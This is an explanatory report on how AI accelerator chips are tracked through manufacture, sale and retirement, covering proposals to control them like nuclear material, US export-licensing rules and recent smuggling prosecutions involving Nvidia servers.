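# Tracking AI Accelerator Chips and Disposing of Retired Ones Under Nuclear- or Chemical-Style Controls

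## AI accelerators and the case for controlling them like weapons materials

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, which consists mostly of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use these chips to train AI models and run them for customers. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The United States requires an export licence to send the more powerful ones to certain countries and buyers, especially in China, but smugglers move some of them there anyway. Researchers and legislators have therefore begun to ask how to track chips from the factory to the scrapyard. One proposal, borrowed from arms control, is that when an owner declares a chip no longer usable, someone else should confirm it.

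AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia model that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, and actual performance can differ. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That figure is already out of date, as Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to late July 2026, more than double that of a year before.

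### From chip to cluster

Training a large model takes many accelerators. Manufacturers put several, commonly eight in the H100 generation, into a server, which is a single computer that also has ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Since 2024 Nvidia has also sold whole racks as single machines. It describes its Blackwell rack as a liquid-cooled cabinet that joins 72 GPUs to 36 ordinary processors. According to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on such hardware, the standard building block of the next generation is eight racks, or 576 GPUs.

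A cluster is a set of servers or racks connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job together. The largest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI, the biggest AI data centre in late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and the record had doubled every seven months since 2024. Much of the difficulty discussed below arises because governments are worried about clusters, while a smuggler can carry a chip or a server.

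Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia, which leads the market, has spent more than $76.7 billion on research and development since its founding in 1993, and over 7.5 million developers write software for its platform, which makes it hard for customers to leave. But Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as makers of its silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers. TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, finds no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

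That concentration is the main reason people think tracking is feasible. A regulator could count new accelerators at the source by visiting only a handful of buildings.

### One chip, from wafer to scrap

About sixteen weeks before an Nvidia accelerator ships, TSMC prints its logic, the part that does the arithmetic, on a wafer with dozens of identical copies. The factory cuts the wafer into separate dies and tests them. About eight weeks later, a packaging plant mounts a die that passed beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

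Packaging is probably the best stage at which to start tracking a chip. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Nearly everything an inspector counted on the packaging line would therefore be an accelerator, while most of the wafers would be for other products. The main weakness of starting at packaging is that a plant could write off working chips as defective and keep them out of the records unless an outsider checked the rejects.

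Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron then build the chip into boards and servers. From this point people mostly trade servers rather than individual chips, and a customs officer's paperwork for a server may not list the accelerators inside.

Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the firm that pays Nvidia is often not the firm that will run the chip. Where an export licence is required, it ties the shipment to a named recipient. Physical inspections are rarer than document checks, but the US government occasionally requires them. A licence it granted in February 2026 to export small numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips to particular Chinese customers requires the chips to be inspected in the United States first.

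Regulators can lose track of a chip each time it is resold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners register their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the entry at each sale. But even a complete list of owners would not show who uses the chips. Most frontier AI developers rent their chips rather than own them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A chip can therefore be at its declared location while an unvetted customer uses it.

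Repairs are a mundane and perhaps underrated problem for tracking chips. When a technician swaps a failed accelerator for a spare, the failed one goes to a workshop, back to the supplier or onto a shelf. Someone who counts only servers won't notice that it has moved.

Eventually the owner retires the chip, because it has broken or because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Little is publicly known about what happens next. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly account for retirements in its totals, since recent sales are much larger than old ones, and it notes that people disagree about how long the hardware lasts. Leaving out retirements is reasonable when estimating the world's computing power, but custody requires a record of what happens to each retired chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track each chip until it is destroyed, and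 compares it to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

Outsiders can evidently find out who bought an AI chip much more easily than which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's data, report that public sources tie 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owning company. Another 1.12 million can be traced only to owners in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch's catalogue of identified facilities accounts for only 15% of the chips, though Epoch searched only for large sites.

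### Three aims, and how much leakage each can bear

People who want to track chips want it for different reasons, and a system that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

Most current policy aims to deny chips to a rival state, which for the United States means China. Success depends on how many chips the rival has in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years on could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Ten thousand smuggled H100s would be 0.4% of that, and ten thousand chips of any kind are about 1% of the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. A leak of that size is embarrassing, but a leak of several hundred thousand would change what Chinese developers can build. Controls with this aim can therefore fail fairly often and still largely achieve it, provided the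 number of leaked chips stays small compared with what the rival can buy or make legally.

Keeping chips from terrorists and other non-state groups is a different kind of task, because the total number of chips hardly matters. A Chinese cloud company could hold fifty thousand chips without affecting this aim, while fifty might be enough to defeat it if they reached a group that already had a dangerous model, since running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. No one seems to have published a convincing figure for how many chips are too many. That number must depend on which models such a group could steal or download and how much computing those models need.

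The third aim, verifying a treaty that limits AI development, allows the least error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted such a treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft forbids any training run above 10^24 operations and covers every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule covers equipment that a mid-sized company could buy.

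An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which explains why MIRI can tolerate them. Three hundred H100s, roughly 1/70,000 of the frontier chips that exist, would need about a hundred days.

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that inspectors could find such a cluster after the fact. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant is conspicuous on a building of its size. In the satellite-image test they cite, a classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, although the sample contained only four of the smaller sites. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre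 container. If the operator is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out an undetected facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The threshold greatly affects how hard a violation would be to hide. Other draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it as high as 10^27 operations. Reaching that in a hundred days would take roughly 300,000 H100s at realistic speeds, and a site that large would be very hard to hide. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires, so a treaty that starts with a high threshold would probably have to lower it.

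If the threshold is low, the treaty depends on catching chips before they disappear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that custody checks could work even when a violator spreads its effort over small clusters, which inspections and satellites are bad at detecting. The obvious gap is old hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of chips in one training run, which would let a violator add older, unregistered chips to its registered ones and cross the threshold undetected. Chips that are worthless to a commercial cloud provider may still be useful for this purpose.

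### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the uranium comparison

The best-known argument for handling chips as weapons material came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a national-security policy with three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation, and competitiveness, which includes making chips at home. Under deterrence, states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It includes compute security, the paper's term for knowing where the high-end chips are and stopping their diversion. The goal of compute security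 is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched ...".

Governments have kept nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare largely by restricting their inputs, and exporters of fissile material track shipments and measure the quantities before and after transit. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that AI chips resemble those inputs in the ways that matter because they are necessary, costly and physical. The paper cites a correlation above 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard benchmarks. Chips require intricate manufacturing, which the paper compares to enrichment, and leading AI companies spend most of their money on computing. Because chips are physical, they can be counted, inspected or seized in transit, unlike an algorithm, which can be emailed abroad.

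The physical point is the strongest of these, and tracking depends entirely on it. The paper relies too heavily on the correlation, which concerns the computing power used to train models. It is good evidence that a group without chips cannot build its own frontier model, but much weaker evidence about a group that only wants to run someone else's. The paper recognises this gap and addresses it with separate measures to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to block misuse of public AI services.

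The three men are also less concerned with China than most writers on export controls. They argue that the United States should want China to guard its own chips, just as it wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, because neither side gains if terrorists get hold of such things. Yet their own example of diversion is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. The same inspectors might well be able to look for both kinds of diversion, but China has no interest in helping them stop chips from reaching China, despite its obvious interest in keeping them from terrorists.

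Hendrycks and colleagues would build on existing export law. Sellers would apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported each resale or move. More enforcement officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would help them between visits. Changes to firmware, the low-level software on the chip, could make an accelerator report its rough location or stop working without fresh authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the firmware to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, though not to be perfect. They would also require verified decommissioning of any accelerator that its owner declares inoperable or obsolete, much as states dispose of chemical or nuclear materials, so that nobody can quietly resell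 it.

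## What US export rules require of chip sellers and buyers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would build their controls on an existing licensing system, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows BIS to keep a list of sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. BIS can change its rules without first consulting the public, and it has done so repeatedly for AI chips since October 2022. Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who owns the buyer.

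### Which chips the rules cover

BIS gives each type of controlled good a code. AI chips come under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Some servers come under other codes because they also do something else that BIS controls, such as encryption. In October 2023, BIS therefore added a ".z" paragraph to nine other codes to keep products that contain a 3A090-class chip under the AI chip controls, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

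The main test is a chip's total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. The formula therefore amounts to multiplying the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If the chip works in several number formats, the highest result counts. BIS ignores the inflated speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the hardware skips some of the zeros.

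Nvidia's H200, for example, peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The TPP is the same at 16 bits because the chip runs half as fast. The newer B200, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, has a TPP of 36,000.

A buyer could get around a limit on speed alone by wiring together many small chips, each just below the limit. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H200's die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4.

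| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres, which excludes many gaming cards.

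A chip's designer knows its TPP, but the factory that makes it may have to rely on what the designer says. Since January 2025 BIS has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's performance, or if the foundry or an approved packager attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An assurance from the end user is not enough. This is one of the strictest duties of inquiry in the export-control system, and it applies at about the stage of production where tracking would be easiest to start. But it only establishes what kind of chip the factory has made, and nobody has to keep a public or official count of the individual chips.

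### Export, re-export and transfer

US rules distinguish between exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Shipping a server from Texas to Singapore is an export, and sending it on to Malaysia is a re-export. If one Malaysian company then sells it to another, or the owner puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, even if the server doesn't move. BIS can require a licence for each, including from people who have never dealt with an American company.

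Many Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. BIS still claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software.

The category can decide whether BIS grants a licence. BIS now reviews applications to send an H200 from the United States to a Chinese customer case by case. If the same chip would be sent to that customer from a warehouse in Singapore, BIS presumes that it should refuse the licence.

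### One licensed sale

If Nvidia had applied before 2026 to sell 1,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit existing products, since AMD's MI325X, which it gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900. The B200 is well above the TPP limit, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

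Nvidia first needs a purchase order, which can be conditional on the licence. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, BIS will generally license no more chips than the order lists. The applicant must state the chips' combined TPP, which here is about 15.8 million. Nvidia then files an application that names the "ultimate consignee", the company that will receive the chips.

Several of the required certifications concern sales and supply in the United States rather than diversion. Nvidia must show that the sale won't delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from them. It must also report how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States, because H200 exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of that amount, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

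Other certifications concern the people who will use the chips. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. It must describe the physical security at the Shanghai site and explain how the cloud company screens its customers. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose parent company is located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. Nvidia must also verify that the cloud company won't pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

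BIS and other government agencies then decide on each application. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and it officially estimates that each one takes 29.7 minutes, which seems low.

Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of chips that it selects itself. The lab can't have a financial stake in the deal, and it must do the testing in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there first. It checks that the chips' processing speed, memory and connections are no better than the application stated. This should stop a seller from passing off a faster chip as an H200. But BIS doesn't require the lab to record serial numbers, though doing so would have been an easy way to start a chain of custody.

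The rules for checks after delivery are much vaguer. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, and it can attach further conditions to a particular licence. The January rule does not itself require anyone to count the chips a year later or report where they are. If the Shanghai company wants to sell them to another Chinese firm, it needs permission for an in-country transfer, which BIS would refuse by default. The company therefore has little reason to ask, and BIS may have no way of noticing if it sells the chips without permission.

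### How the rules have changed since January 2025

On 15 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually known as the diffusion rule. It put countries into tiers and, with some exceptions, required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country. It also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

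However, BIS did not formally repeal the diffusion rule until November 2026. For eighteen months the printed regulations required licences that the agency had told exporters they didn't need. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, this left people unsure whether parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance were still valid.

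On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries cannot buy advanced chips without a licence, a point that had been disputed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is in, say, Malaysia. The article suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for eighteen months. Trump administration officials denied that there had ever been a gap in the rules.

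BIS's January 2026 rule partly supports the officials. It says BIS was maintaining its presumption of denial for companies outside China with a Chinese parent, which would make little sense if those companies didn't need a licence. But a passing remark in a rule about H200s is a poor way to notify sellers, and the guidance BIS issued four months later suggests that not everyone had understood the requirement.

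The biggest recent change came on 16 November 2026, when BIS released its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Under a recent executive order, BIS uses "super intelligence" to mean any artificial intelligence. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

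Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. They already needed one for three groups of countries that include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

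The five-country requirement closes a gap in the earlier rules. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a prosecution in which shipments for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with paperwork that looked valid, because neither destination required a licence. Now an exporter must name a recipient, and BIS can refuse the licence. However, there is a large exemption based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. An American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs no licence under this provision if the reporting requirements are met.

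The same rule also restricts renting. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

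Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is far smaller than a frontier cluster, so the threshold is strict enough if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training leading models on rented chips. It would be far too loose for MIRI's draft treaty, because 760 H200s could reach the treaty's training limit in about forty days.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one for this purpose, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese company could apparently still rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected providers. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. An operator already above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. A licence can also become necessary later, when a data centre takes on new customers. Whichever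 company holds the chips must then obtain it, even if that company had no part in the original sale.

### What a seller has to find out

Much of a seller's liability depends on what it knew. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided the facts. BIS's general guidance allows an exporter to believe its customer unless there is a warning sign, such as a buyer whose business has no evident use for the product or a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. Without such a sign or a specific rule, the seller doesn't have to investigate further, for example by visiting the data centre before the sale. The general guidance also doesn't require it to track the chips afterwards.

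In its November rule, BIS goes further and requires exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A seller therefore has to identify the customer's ultimate parent and ask whether the data centre will rent out large amounts of computing. It has less reason to ask about small tenants, since they don't by themselves trigger the new requirement.

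The maximum penalties are severe. A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties, generally without proving intent, of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $10 million shipment of servers, the maximum would be $20 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether, or put a foreign buyer on its Entity List, which makes it illegal to supply that buyer with controlled goods without a licence.

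A standard based on knowledge is weak because a company may do better by not knowing much. Investigators can punish wilful blindness, but they have to distinguish it from an ordinary lack of curiosity about a good customer. A seller's own sales records may also reveal little. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that in fiscal 2025 Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but less than 2% to goods it shipped there. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. That may well be true of most of them, and the practice is legal, but it made the billing figures almost useless as a guide to where the chips were.

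### Nvidia's account of its duties

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony on 3 December 2026 that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said the company evaluates sales and looks for warning signs, but that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Huang also told the committee he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, or would divert them, to China. This statement is carefully limited to what Nvidia believed, but a company can break the law by going ahead with a sale when it is aware that a violation is highly probable. The statement also does not establish whether Nvidia asked enough questions to form an accurate belief.

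In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators of both parties pressed Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that he had never given the executive confidential information, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

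His position on smuggling in general has shifted. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's larger systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Caro notes that at the hearing he accepted that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, and said that a vast supply chain had "sources of leakages".

EconoTimes reports that Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Nvidia announced the post on 30 November, three days before the hearing. It has also appointed a vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling. Reporting to the board is probably the most useful of the organisational changes, because a compliance officer who answered only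 to the chief executive would find it hard to block a large sale he wanted. The rules described here do not require any of these measures, and Nvidia could reverse them.

### Scrapped chips

No US export rule appears to require the owner of a controlled chip to report scrapping the chip or prove its destruction. The rules apply to a retired chip only when someone sells, moves or repurposes it. A worn H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as a new one because TPP depends on the manufacturer's rated peak, so selling it to China requires the same licence. A company in Malaysia now also needs a licence to sell used H200s to another company there.

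A sale inside the United States is not an export, so an American cloud company can sell its old accelerators to a domestic dealer without a licence, as long as it doesn't know that they are going abroad illegally. The same applies when the dealer or the next buyer resells them domestically.

The 3A090 entry has no paragraph on broken chips and no test for how much damage removes a chip from control. An exporter could reasonably argue that a crushed die has no processing performance and is therefore not controlled, but a smuggler could make the same argument about working servers labeled "scrap". BIS has no standard certificate of destruction for telling the two apart.

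Sellers may also discard their export records too soon for them to help. Exporters generally have to keep records for five years, so the seller of a chip sold in 2026 may be free to throw them away in 2031, around the time the owner is deciding what to do with the chip.

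## How controlled chips reach forbidden buyers

The smugglers in the main US cases bought their chips rather than stealing them. They usually placed an ordinary order, lied about who would use the hardware, and sent it to China through a third country.

Most public information about chip smuggling comes from court records and journalism, so it over-represents smugglers who got caught. Much of it is also unproven, because complaints and indictments contain prosecutors' allegations, and only a guilty plea or guilty verdict establishes guilt. In the cases below, several defendants have pleaded guilty, others deny the charges or have yet to answer them, and at least two are beyond prosecutors' reach.

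### The usual route

The typical scheme starts with a company that can legally buy the chips. It might be a shell company, a small computer dealer or a data-centre firm in Southeast Asia. It tells the supplier that it will use the servers itself or sell them to an acceptable customer. The supplier gets paid in full, and its records show a normal sale.

The servers then go to a transit country, most often Malaysia or Singapore, and someone there forwards them to mainland China or Hong Kong. Malaysia and Singapore have large data-centre industries, so an order for several hundred servers looks plausible. Until November 2026, most exports there also needed no licence, which helped smugglers. The new licence requirement covers five countries, and smugglers may respond by shipping through others. Japan is not among the five, and Japanese companies already feature in two of the cases below.

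A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so usually no crime occurs until somebody ships the chips abroad or lies on the export papers, which leaves investigators little time to act. Some purchases may never involve an obvious crime. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) summarises a CBS News investigation, which found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia.

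Payments for the chips often take a more direct route than the hardware. In the Los Angeles, Tampa and Houston cases, prosecutors traced payments directly to China or Hong Kong. In the California case of October 2026, the money came from Malaysia, but the payers were two shipping companies, which is odd because shippers are normally paid to move servers and don't pay for them. A bank may therefore be better placed than a chip supplier to spot a front company, since the supplier sees only the front's own payment.

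### Small front companies

The Los Angeles case concerns ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, founded shortly after the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in October 2022. Federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. Investigators identified at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies had paid ALX for the goods, but a company in China had sent it $1 million in January 2024. These are allegations from a complaint, the earliest stage of a federal case, and neither defendant had entered a plea when the department announced the arrests.

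The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment of four people, Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Prosecutors say Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa front company that posed as an estate agency but never took part in a property deal, and that Raymond supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The group allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, and received more than $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

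A Tampa man who had used the fake estate agency has since pleaded guilty to export violations, according to *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 8 December 2026). His plea doesn't establish the guilt of the other defendants.

Four hundred A100s would add almost nothing to China's total computing power. The A100 dates from 2020 and is about a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. But at realistic speeds, that many could reach the 10^24-operation training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than eight months.

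In the larger Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case.

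The $160 million probably overstates what reached China. Covering Katy, a local news site, cites court documents showing that Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a North Carolina supplier but paid only $53 million. A supplier that checked would have found warning signs, including that the company had been inactive for ten years and operated from a vacant office suite.

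Prosecutors have charged two other men in connection with the Houston investigation, and Hsu's guilty plea does not prove the allegations against them. Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries bought Nvidia chips under false pretences and that his workers relabelled them with an invented brand before export. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the goods for a logistics company in Hong Kong and discussed what to tell US authorities after they detained a shipment.

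### Resellers and insiders

An established computer dealer has a reason to order servers, so its purchases may arouse less suspicion than those of a dormant shell company. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in City of Industry, California. A three-count indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), Lui and others allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, named acceptable end users in false documents, and routed the goods through Malaysia and Singapore. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Lui has not been convicted.

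The biggest case involves people inside a manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior executive of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer. Super Micro says it is not a defendant.

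According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if they were for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to that company, which had them repacked and sent to China. The indictment alleges that the conspirators gave Super Micro's compliance staff false documents and later showed inspectors non-working replicas.

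The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news stories often give that total as the size of the scheme. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They say the conspiracy was much larger than the shipments in those few weeks, but they did not say in their announcement how much of the remaining $2 billion worth went to China.

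A new indictment on 8 December 2026 added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case and alleged that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Senators had asked Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, five days earlier. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

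Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes how the scheme allegedly got around a compliance check. Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers and told him in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry.

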